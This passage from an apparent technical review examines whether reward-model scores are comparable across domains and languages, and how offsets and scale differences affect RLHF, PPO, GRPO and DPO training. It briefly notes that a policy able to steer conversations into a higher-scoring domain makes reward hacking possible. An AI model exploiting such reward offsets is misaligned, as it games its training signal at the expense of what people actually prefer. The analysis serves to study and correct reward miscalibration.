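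Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall result of the models the paper lists but scored 81.2 on Ties, while a 70-billion-parameter judge that ranked lower overall scored 90.6. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model whose averages differed so much between datasets in *Rufus-Air*, scored 72.9. Ties therefore measures something that overall accuracy doesn't, but it can't show whether domains share a scale, because multiplying every score in a domain by 10 enlarges both the gap and the spread and leaves the result unchanged.

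Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use another definition of calibration. A response's calibrated reward is the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. They took 10 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, generated 100 responses to each and plotted every response's score against its rank. For most prompts, the points lay well away from the line that perfect calibration in this sense requires, and the distance varied by prompt.

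This finding shows that reward scores are spread out differently for different prompts, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because the comparison uses no human labels. A reward model that predicted every human choice perfectly would fail the test if most responses to a prompt were about equally good, because their scores would rightly bunch together. Replacing scores with ranks makes any model pass, even one that scores at random. The test covered only ten prompts and didn't compare annotator pools.

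Ranks give every prompt a common range from 0 to 1. By Balashankar and colleagues' error bound, 100 sampled responses are enough to estimate all the ranks for a prompt to within 0.14 with 95% probability. Using a larger model as the judge, they found that training on ranks gave better results than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar results on summarisation. But, as with a judge's fixed reference response, the same rank is a higher standard in a domain where the starting model writes well.

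### Whether a single score means anything

Meta tested individual reward scores directly for Llama 2. Three annotators rated each response in a test set on a scale of 1 to 7, and Meta plotted the average reward score against the rating, separately for its helpfulness and safety models. Meta judged the scores well calibrated and concluded that they could serve as a pointwise measure even though it had trained the models on pairwise comparisons.

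Meta relied on this conclusion in training. Any response that the safety model scored below 0.15 received its reward from that model instead of the helpfulness model. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses. The extra loss term for safe and unsafe responses may partly explain these results, since it gave the safety model information about absolute levels that pairwise comparisons alone don't provide.

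The check has the same pooling problem as ECE. Suppose scores rise 1 point per rating point in both domains, but every advice score is 3 points too high. Repairs rated 4 and 5 score 1 and 2, while advice with those ratings scores 4 and 5. With equal numbers of each, the pooled averages are 2.5 and 3.5, so the average score still rises 1 point per rating point. The only sign of the offset would be the scatter around the averages. Meta showed the scatter but didn't separate the results by subject or annotator pool.

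Agnihotri and Kapoor hold the opposite view, that Bradley–Terry scores are "only meaningful within one prompt". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise says that a single score has no probabilistic meaning, and that uses such as safety filters need an added calibration step.

Agnihotri and Kapoor applied $\sigma$ to the raw scores of a public reward model trained on preference pairs and treated the results as probabilities of correctness. The model predicted 90% where the true rate was 47%. This test is somewhat unfair because Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. After Platt scaling on just 100 labelled answers, the model's ECE fell from 0.455 to 0.073.

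Their alternative is a 26-billion-parameter model, built by their company, that reads a problem and an answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. They average its output over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect" and then apply Platt scaling. With 100 labels for each method, it beat the preference-trained model at judging single answers, the task closer to its own training, with a Brier score of 0.184 against 0.217. It did much worse on RM-Bench's preference pairs, which are closer to the other model's training, with a score of 0.160 against 0.079.

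Another test used 1,024 answers in each of five domains to check whether one calibration carries over from one domain to others. The two Platt parameters were fitted on mathematics alone.

| Domain | Answers that are correct | ECE with the mathematics fit | Correct among answers given over 90% before the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 36% | 0.048 | 87% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 0.074 | 94% |
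| Following instructions (IFEval) | 50% | 0.075 | 91% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39% | 0.088 | 76% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 60% | 0.142 | 74% |

These results show that a reward designed to be a probability can still mean different things in different domains. They don't concern annotator pools, because the domains differ by subject and the labels record correctness. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it misses cases that fail a hidden test. Refitting with 100 labelled coding answers reduced the error in that domain to 0.090.

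They then used the calibrated probability as the reward to train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. Over 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the reward had an ECE of 0.074. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the ECE was 0.11. The reward predicted that 28% of answers were correct, but only 17% were. Accuracy reached 74.1%, against 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be noise.

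A judge's calibration can worsen on hard problems even if the judge still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well. Suppose a certain kind of answer is four times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, such an answer has an 80% chance of being correct. If only 17% are correct, its chance is 45%. A judge calibrated on the first set and used on the second would be overconfident about every answer, by a constant amount in log-odds. Any two domains with different success rates can have this problem.

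The training result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run per reward on one small model in one subject, and the researchers were testing their own company's product. It is also weak evidence on whether rewards can be compared across prompts, because the training method subtracts the average reward for each prompt, which would cancel any offset between them.

Meta and the two researchers disagree less than it seems, because they are answering different questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor are right that training on pairs guarantees nothing about score levels. Meta was describing what its trained models happened to learn, and the HelpSteer selections described earlier showed that such levels can be informative. Agnihotri and Kapoor's own data also suggest this. In their test of single answers, each prompt had only one answer, so every comparison was between prompts. The preference-trained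 model still scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski similarly found that, across the prompts in HelpSteer, a model's average score for a prompt correlated moderately with the average human rating, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.58.

Training on absolute labels doesn't ensure that scores are comparable either. Peng and colleagues trained *WildReward* on how satisfied users seemed in their next message, so that its scores would be comparable between prompts. On 948 held-out conversations, it separated satisfied from dissatisfied users better than several models trained on preference pairs, but the same automated procedure had produced both the training and test labels. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used *WildReward* to pick the best 30% of HelpSteer responses,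 the selected responses had an average human rating of 3.24, about the same as for the six public reward models described earlier.

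## The same answer scored in different languages

The 16-point difference between datasets in the *Rufus-Air* table may partly reflect better answers. Scoring the same answer in two languages is a cleaner test of whether scores are comparable. Suppose a laboratory translates the flatmate question and the tactful reply into Hindi, and the reward model gives the English version a score of 2 and the Hindi version a score of 3. If the translation is as good as the original, the extra point is a mismatch, because the advice is the same. This test also doesn't require anyone to weigh tact against correctness.

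In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench's pairs of better and worse responses into 22 other languages, with Chinese in two scripts. They removed items that depended on English, such as a prompt asking for two rhymes for "moon", which left about 2,870 items per language.

They used the translations to test ranking. Prompted judges were on average 3% less accurate outside English, while scalar reward models were more than 8% less accurate, and the worst of them more than 13%. Translation also sometimes changed which of the same two responses a model ranked higher, most often in general chat. But a ranking test doesn't measure score levels, and nobody used this benchmark to compare them until two years later.

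### One threshold for 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Cambridge, tested four scalar reward models and four prompted judges on the English benchmark and its 22 translations. It used about 100 prompts per language in each of four categories and scored only the worse response in each pair, because those scores vary more.

The judges rated responses from 1 to 5, following instructions in the same language as the responses. Hindi responses averaged 3.71, English 3.25 and Italian 3.20. The reward models scored Greek responses highest on average and English lowest.

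Languages with less training data tended to score higher. The researchers estimated each language's training data from its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. This share had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the average reward score, where −1 would mean the two orders were exactly reversed. Indonesian was one exception, since it has less web text than French or Spanish but scored lower than both.

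The researchers then set one threshold for each reward model and category, at the median of all scores, and counted how many responses passed in each language. The table gives averages over the four reward models. Scores are normalised, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest pass rates across languages.

| Category | English score | Greek score | Gap in pass rates | Gap after subtracting each language's offset |
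|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.46 | 1.23 | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Chat-Hard (trickier pairs) | −0.82 | 0.80 | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 0.36 | 0.81 | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | −2.15 | −0.69 | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports the 43-point gap alongside ranking accuracy of more than 90%. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the paper lists accuracy by language only for Chat and Safety, where it is often below 90%. A fairer comparison includes only the cases where a model ranked more than 95% of pairs correctly, and in those cases pass rates still differed by up to 34 points.

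One of the models, Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B, correctly ranked 93% of the English safety pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. Under the same threshold, 23% of the English responses passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One prompt asked, "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both languages, the model scored the reply that challenged the premise higher than the one that accepted it. But the reply that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. These two versions of the same reply are about 8 points apart. Between two different responses to one prompt, a gap that large would predict that people choose the higher-scoring one more than 99.9% of the time.

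The researchers repeated the test with two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, on the Safety and Chat-Hard prompts. Pass rates differed between languages by 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B, and both judges were again lenient towards Hindi and Hebrew. The paper calls them frontier models, but both came out in April 2025, so the result may not hold for the strongest judges of late 2026.

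A mismatch can also make a filter stricter outside English. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* cites a 2024 finding by Nogara and colleagues that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, would moderate about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets.

### Offset, scale and what remains

The last column of the table shows how much of the mismatch is a constant offset. For each reward model and category, the researchers estimated a language's offset as the difference between its average score $\mu_\ell$ and the average over all languages, then subtracted it from every score in that language:

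$$\hat b(\ell) = \mu_\ell - \mu_{\text{all}}, \qquad s'(x,\ell) = s(x,\ell) - \hat b(\ell).$$

This is equivalent to keeping the original scores and giving each language its own threshold, $T + \hat b(\ell)$. The paper reports that the correction removes 100% of the variation in average scores between languages, which is guaranteed because subtracting each language's average difference makes the averages equal. The change in pass rates is more informative. The average gap between the highest and lowest of the 23 languages' pass rates fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points. Part of the remaining gap is probably chance, because each rate is based on only about 100 responses. However, the researchers tested the offsets on the same responses they had used to estimate them, which makes the correction look better than it would on new ones.

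A laboratory couldn't correct the scores with one offset per language. The difference between Greek and English was 0.45 in reasoning and 1.62 in Chat-Hard, and one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored English reasoning responses higher than those in any other language. The right correction therefore depends on the kind of prompt and the model as well as the language, which has to be identified correctly.

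Differences in scale seem to be smaller. After the correction, the standard deviation of scores was largest in English (5.92) and smallest in Persian (4.69), and 17 of the 23 languages fell between 4.88 and 5.39. Because the responses were the same, a given difference in quality seems to produce a score gap about 26% larger in English than in Persian. If gaps within a prompt stretched by the same factor, a 1-point gap in Persian would become 1.26 points in English, and the predicted preference for the higher-scoring response would rise from 73% to 78%. This estimate is rough because the standard deviations describe responses to different prompts.

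The researchers also split the variation in the corrected scores into two parts. On average, 81% came from differences between responses that held across languages, and 19% came from particular responses scoring unusually high or low in particular languages. Differences in scale would count towards the 19%, but standard deviations this similar can account for only about 1 percentage point of it, so most of it would remain even if a laboratory corrected every offset and scale.

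The offset correction also calls for care because the averages come only from the worse response in each pair. A high average for a language could mean that the model scores everything in it too high, or that the model is bad at recognising faults in it. Suppose a good English reply scores 4 and a bad one −4. In the first case, the model might add 2 points to everything in Hindi, giving 6 and −2. In the second, it might halve both scores, giving 2 and −2. The bad Hindi reply gets −2 either way. Subtracting 2 points corrects the scores in the first case, but in the second it wrongly lowers the good reply from 2 to 0.

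The paper's accuracy figures give the second explanation some support. The Skywork model in the Ukrainian example ranked 99% of chat pairs correctly in English, but only 85% in Greek and Arabic, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. The reward models gave worse responses their highest average scores in those same four languages. Average scores for the better responses would help to settle which explanation is right. If they are also higher in these languages, the models are lenient, and if they are lower, the models are compressing the scores.

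### Why less familiar languages might score higher

The Cambridge researchers suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are uncertain. They measured uncertainty by the total surprise of a response's tokens, the fragments into which a language model divides text:

$$\text{surprise} = -\sum_{j} \log P(t_j \mid \text{earlier text}).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the underlying language model gives to token $t_j$. For one Llama model, the Hebrew responses were 2.6 times as surprising as the English ones. Across the 23 languages, average surprise and average reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 for the four reward models combined.

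They used the total because text in an unfamiliar language is split into more tokens, so averaging per token can hide the extra surprise. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating language models across languages, supports that choice. It measured surprise on English text and four German translations. The total was lower for English than for each translation, whereas other measures ranked the two languages differently depending on the translation.

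But the surprise per token was almost the same in Hebrew and English, at 33.97 and 33.52, so nearly all of the difference in the totals comes from the number of tokens. The measure therefore can't separate unfamiliarity from length. A reward model that has learned to favour longer responses might score Hebrew higher for that reason alone. The values per token are also implausibly large. A model that gave equal probability to each of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average less than 12, so there may be an error in the calculation.

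Other measures of uncertainty avoid this problem. URM, one of the reward models, rates several attributes of a response separately. Scores were higher in languages where those ratings differed more from one another, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The researchers also sampled five judgements of each response from two of the prompted judges. Scores were again higher in languages where the five judgements differed more, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

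Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the score differences between languages. Even after the researchers accounted for surprise, knowing a response's language improved the prediction of its score in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category. If uncertainty itself raised scores, more surprising responses should also score higher within a single language. They did in the reasoning category, but in Chat-Hard they tended to score lower for three of the four reward models.

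### Whether translation changed the answers

The test depends on the translations being as good as the originals. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* describes them as professional human translations, but Gureja and colleagues made them with Google Translate. People then evaluated the output and filtered out prompts with several errors. Native speakers also chose between the two responses for a sample of items in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. After corrections to the benchmark, they agreed with its preferred response 94% to 98% of the time. This is good evidence that translation preserved which response was better, but not that it preserved the quality of each response.

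Poor translation doesn't easily explain the main pattern. Machine translation is usually worse for languages with less training data, and clumsy text should lower a score if the reward model detects it. But answers in these languages scored higher, so translation errors may be making the mismatch look smaller than it is.

English could be a special case because only the English responses were untranslated. Translation software may smooth out careless wording that a reward model penalises in the original. This could help explain why English scored lowest, but not why Greek scored so much higher than French, since both were translations.

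Gureja and colleagues tested the effect of translation quality by comparing Google Translate with a weaker open system. They found that reward models ranked 1% to 3% more pairs correctly with the better translations, but didn't report how the scores themselves changed, so the effect on score levels is still unknown. Scoring several independent translations of each response would reveal it.

### Other tests across languages

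Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, left the prompt in its original language and translated only the response. For each language, they took 100 questions about cultural knowledge and compared the scores of ten translations of each response. They measured consistency as $e^{-k|\Delta|}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference from the score in the prompt's own language and $k$ is a constant. This equals 1 when the scores match and falls towards 0 as the difference grows.

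Reward models that did better on the paper's cultural benchmark were more consistent, but all of them showed some imbalance between languages, and two favoured English. This doesn't contradict the low English scores in the Cambridge test, where the prompt changed language along with the response. The differences are also less clearly mistakes here, because an English reply to a question in Chinese is worse for most people who ask in Chinese, and a good reward model should score it lower.

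*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) also provides some evidence of consistent scores. It used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model behind the *Rufus-Air* table. The model's preference training was entirely in English. Two language models answered translated prompts in seven European languages, and the researchers judged from a qualitative check that the reward model scored consistently within and across languages.

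That check is weaker than a test with translated responses, because each language had its own answers. If a language model writes worse Danish than English, equal average scores would mean that the reward model scores Danish too high. The choice of languages also matters. In the Cambridge results, the average scores for Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish covered only about a quarter of the range across all 23 languages. *CroCo* used the scores to pair better responses with worse ones for training. Training on one language at a time required little comparability between languages, but in the multilingual version a pair could mix languages, so picking the better response meant comparing scores across them. The researchers checked that this version did not simply choose English responses and reject the others, but that doesn't establish that equally good answers in different languages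 scored the same.

Automatic metrics have a similar problem even without human preference labels. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, rewarded a response for its similarity in meaning to a reference answer, which could be in another language. When they scored translations of the reference answers themselves, the similarity varied systematically with the pair of languages. Their simpler correction subtracts an offset for each pair:

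$$r = s - \lambda(\mu_{ij} - \mu_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $s$ is the raw similarity, $\mu_{ij}$ is the average similarity of equivalent answers in languages $i$ and $j$, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In one example, the question and the reference answer were in Korean. A Korean response had a raw similarity of 0.937, and a more informative Chinese response had 0.934. After the correction, the Korean response scored 0.905 and the Chinese response scored 0.926, so the Chinese response ranked higher.

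Guo and colleagues improved their language models by training on corrected rewards, but they didn't test their multilingual method with uncorrected ones, so their results don't show that the correction caused the gain. *XQ-MEval* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in metrics that grade translations. Scores fell in different ranges for different languages even when translation quality was matched, and normalising them brought the ranges closer.

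### From languages to annotator pools

None of these tests isolates the effect of separate annotator pools. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* doesn't describe the training data of its reward models, but Gureja and colleagues note that developers train reward models mainly in English. A model with few or no Hindi labels has to extrapolate its Hindi scores from other languages. The mismatch in the Cambridge test therefore probably arose without any Hindi annotators, so differences in strictness or noise between Hindi and English annotators probably don't explain it.

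Hiring Hindi annotators wouldn't necessarily remove the difference in scores. Their labels could teach the model to recognise faults in Hindi, which would help if it had been compressing its scores. But if they only compared responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to every Hindi score would still leave the fit unchanged. A noisier pool or a different rule for merging votes could also give Hindi a different scale. The Cambridge results are good evidence that real reward models give different baseline scores to domains they can recognise, as in the earlier example of the domain marker, but we can't infer much from them about how large the mismatch between two pools would be or which pool's domain would score higher.

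Existing multilingual labels can't separate the effect of language from that of the annotators, since in HelpSteer3-Preference the vendor changed along with the language. A laboratory could separate them by having bilingual annotators label a set of pairs in both English and Hindi, then having separate English and Hindi pools label the same pairs. It would train several reward models on each set of labels, as in the experiment suggested earlier for MultiPref. If the difference between Hindi and English scores for the same translated responses consistently differed between the two sets of labels, the choice of annotators would be responsible.

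## What a mismatch does to policy training

A mismatch between domains affects the trained language model only if training passes it on. Most training methods cancel an offset, at least on average. Few correct a difference in scale, and the best-known method that does also discards information about how strongly people preferred one response to another.

### The policy that training aims for

RLHF rewards the policy for high scores but charges it for moving away from the model it started as. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, training tries to maximise

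$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The *KL divergence* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical, and its unit is the *nat*. The *KL penalty* is this distance multiplied by $\beta$. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the formula for the best possible policy:

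$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding an offset $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the offset cancels. It also doesn't change how suboptimal policies rank, because it shifts the objective by the same amount for all of them. The offset matters only when the policy can steer a conversation into another domain, which makes reward hacking possible.

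The scale does not cancel, because multiplying every score by $a$ changes the exponent to $a\,r/\beta$, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. A domain with doubled scores is therefore trained as if its KL penalty were half that of the other domains.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the starting model writes the tactful reply and the blunt one equally often. If the tactful reply scores 1 point more, the best policy favours it by $e^{2}$ to 1. That policy writes the tactful reply 88% of the time and is 0.33 nats from the starting model. With a gap of 2 points, the best policy writes the tactful reply 98% of the time and is 0.60 nats from the starting model. So if hurried annotators shrink the gap from 2 points to 1, the policy will be blunt 12% of the time instead of 2%.

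A mismatch can also affect the domain whose scores are correct. Some developers adjust $\beta$ to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the starting model, and *Direct Preference Optimization* used such targets in its comparison runs. Suppose half the prompts are about code and half ask for advice, all score gaps are 1 point, and the target is 0.33 nats. If the advice scores double, the average distance rises to 0.47 nats, and the developers have to raise $\beta$ to about 0.73 to return to the target. The policy then writes the tactful reply 94% of the time and the clean repair 80% of the time, down from 88% for the clean repair before the advice scores doubled.

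Domains also affect each other through habits that the policy can't easily confine to one of them. In an extreme case, the policy must write long answers at the same rate for every prompt. Coding annotators prefer short answers by 1 point and advice annotators prefer long ones by 1 point, so the preferences cancel and the rate stays at 50%. Doubling the advice scores creates an average preference of half a point for long answers. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the policy then writes long answers 73% of the time, including to programmers. Adding 3 points to every advice score instead would leave the rate at 50%.

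With no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, however small the gap. Reward scale then affects only how fast each domain improves and which domain prevails when they conflict. Lambert reports that many projects that train models to reason have switched the penalty off. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that rule-based checkers remain accurate however far the policy moves, whereas a learned reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on. The penalty is therefore most useful for preference rewards, whose scales can differ between annotator pools.

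### How an offset becomes noise

Training can't compute the best policy directly, because it would have to score every possible response. Instead, it samples a response $y$ and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad A = r(x,y) - b.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. The *advantage* $A$ is the reward minus the baseline $b$. The update makes the response more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

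This simple method is called REINFORCE. Its average update is the same for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an equal push on every response, weighted by how often each comes up, cancels out.

This example shows the effect of a poor baseline. The clean and clumsy repairs score 2 and 1, and the tactful and blunt replies score 5 and 4 after the 3-point offset. For each prompt, the policy gives each of the two responses half the time. With a step size of 1, the table shows how much one sample changes the log-odds in favour of the better response.

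| Baseline | Clean repair sampled | Clumsy repair sampled | Tactful reply sampled | Blunt reply sampled | Average in each domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −0.5 | +2.5 | −2 | +0.25 |
| 3 for every prompt | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| The prompt's own average, 1.5 or 4.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

With a shared baseline of 3, training discourages the clean repair when it is sampled, as in the earlier example. But it discourages the clumsy repair twice as strongly, so the clean repair gains on average. The offset adds variance to the update without biasing its average. With no baseline, the noise in one advice sample is nine times the size of the average update, so it takes 81 samples to bring the noise down to that size, compared with 9 with the shared baseline.

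Real score differences are large enough for this to matter. In the *Rufus-Air* data, the average Arena score was about 21 points above the average HH-RLHF score, while the gap between chosen and rejected responses was only 4 or 5 points. If a policy's responses scored like these and training used a baseline halfway between the two averages, the same calculation gives about 18 samples for an Arena prompt and 25 for an HH-RLHF prompt.

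*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes a common form of shared baseline, the running average of all rewards so far. It argues that noise is less harmful in RLHF than in other kinds of reinforcement learning, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few likely words. In its experiments, basic policy-gradient training beat the more elaborate PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. But each policy was trained on one preference dataset at a time, so offsets between datasets could not affect it.

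*PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the response so far, and uses this prediction as the baseline. Because the value function reads the prompt, it can learn that advice scores run 3 points higher, and the extra noise then disappears.

Until the value function learns the offset, the effect on the policy depends on $\lambda$, which controls how much PPO relies on the value function's predictions instead of the actual reward. If the predictions are too low by $c$ throughout a response, a token $k$ steps before the end gets an extra advantage of $c\lambda^k$. At $\lambda=1$ every token gets the same extra advantage, which only adds noise. At $\lambda=0.95$ and $c=3$, a token 20 steps from the end gets an extra 1.08, and one 100 steps from the end gets 0.02. Tokens that lead to a quick ending therefore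 get undeserved credit, and the policy drifts towards short answers in that domain, or towards long ones if the predictions are too high.

Ahmadian and colleagues found that reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$. PPO also *clips* its updates, ignoring some that would move the policy too far. Which updates it clips depends on the sign of the advantage, so an offset could also cause slight bias here, but in their runs clipping took effect less than 5% of the time.

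### Baselines from the same prompt

A baseline calculated from other responses to the same prompt removes the offset without having to learn it. In *RLOO* (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the policy writes $k$ responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r(x,y_j).$$

Any constant added to all the scores for a prompt appears in both terms and cancels, even with only two responses. Leaving the response's own score out of the baseline keeps the update unbiased. However, the policy has to write several responses to every prompt. A version that needs fewer responses, which *Direct Preference Optimization* attributes to earlier work, uses the score of a human-written answer as the baseline.

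Dr. GRPO (Liu and colleagues) subtracts the average reward of the group, including the response itself, from each response's reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that each resulting advantage equals the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. With eight responses, each advantage is 7/8 of its RLOO value, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

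Neither method changes the scale. If the advice scores double, the advice advantages double too, and the policy learns from advice as though its learning rate were twice as high.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

*GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, adds a division. If $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for one prompt, the advantage is

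$$A_i = \frac{r(x,y_i) - \mu_x}{\sigma_x}.$$

Doubling the scores doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so GRPO removes a difference in scale as well as an offset. But it normalizes each prompt separately, and a small spread within one prompt may come from similar responses rather than from how the annotators score. If the policy writes a clean repair that scores 2 and a clumsy one that scores 1, their advantages are +1 and −1. Two nearly identical replies that score 2.01 and 2.00 get the same advantages, although the reward model predicts that only 50.25% of people would prefer the first.

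The division changes where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. Lambert notes that GRPO typically applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, so the division increases the effect of the reward without changing the penalty. With two possible responses, groups of eight and $\beta=0.5$, the reward and the penalty balance when the policy gives the better response about 99.5% of the time, whether the reward gap is 2 points or 0.01. The formula for the best policy gives 98% for a gap of 2 points and 50.5% for a gap of 0.01.

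The problem is worse for reward models than for answers that a program marks right or wrong. When all eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight in a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Reward-model scores almost never tie, so eight equally good replies still get slightly different scores, and GRPO turns those differences into a full-size update.

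Liu and colleagues dropped the division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update is proportional to $\sigma_x$ and Dr. GRPO's to $\sigma_x^2$. A group split evenly between right and wrong has a standard deviation of 0.50, and a group split 7 to 1 has 0.33, so the evenly split group's update is 1.5 times as large under GRPO and 2.3 times as large under Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore overstates the effect when it says GRPO's updates are largest on prompts where almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong.

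The extra weight can be useful. In a simplified simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. The argument is weaker for preferences, since a small spread in scores may only mean that people don't mind which reply they get. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that dividing by a very small number can make training unstable.

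Dividing doesn't make the advantages accurate either. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, with or without the division, training underestimates the advantage of correct answers to difficult prompts if it discards the groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. Training can therefore treat two domains with different success rates unequally even when their rewards are on the same scale.

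### Normalising over a batch or a domain

Developers can calculate the standard deviation over more than one prompt. The oldest practice is to subtract the mean of the whole batch and divide by the batch's standard deviation. The mean acts as a shared baseline, which adds noise, and the division rescales every domain by the same factor. In the example with scores of 2, 1, 5 and 4, the standard deviation is 1.58. Without the offset it would be 0.5, so the offset makes every update about three times smaller, in both coding and advice.

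Advantages depend on which responses are normalised together. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) trained coding agents through several *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Using the same normalisation formula, it compared calculating the mean and standard deviation within each harness with calculating them across all harnesses. If every attempt succeeds in one harness and fails in another, normalising within each harness gives every attempt an advantage of zero, while pooling gives the successes positive advantages and the failures negative ones. Pooling two domains with different offsets would likewise give positive and negative advantages to responses that were all equally good for their own prompts.

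A better way to correct the scale between domains is to subtract each prompt's own mean and divide by a standard deviation shared across the domain. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, use

$$A_i = \frac{r(x,y_i)-\mu_x}{\sigma_d}, \qquad \sigma_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{x\in d}\sigma_x^2},$$

where $n_d$ is the number of prompts from domain $d$ in the batch. If all the advice scores double, $\sigma_d$ doubles and the advantages stay the same. But a prompt with a gap of 2 still gets advantages twice as large as an advice prompt with a gap of 1.

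The formula averages the variation *within* prompts, which matters when scores have no common zero. Suppose a domain has two prompts, and the scores for each have a standard deviation of 0.5, but one prompt's scores centre on 0 and the other's on 10. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5, while pooling all the scores would give about 5 and make the advantages ten times too small.

Other projects, such as *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), apply GRPO's division to each prompt and then normalise the advantages again within each task category. After the first step, every group with any variation has the same spread, so the second step mostly scales up advantages to compensate for groups with no variation. If three quarters of a category's groups have no variation, the second division roughly doubles the advantages in the rest. It can't restore the differences in preference strength that the first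 division removed.

Even giving every domain's rewards the same standard deviation assumes that the typical gap between two responses should matter equally in every domain. If programmers really care twice as much about a clean fix as other people care about tact, this correction erases that difference, just as it erases a difference caused by hurried annotators.

### Training directly on the choices

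DPO, the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy by putting its implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, into the usual Bradley–Terry loss. That loss depends only on the difference in reward between replies to the same prompt, so an offset has no effect and DPO needs no baseline. Differences in scale still affect the policy. With enough labels and $\beta=0.5$, the policy gives the tactful reply 88% of the time if 73% of annotators choose it, and 98% of the time if 88% choose it, as it would with a perfectly fitted reward model.

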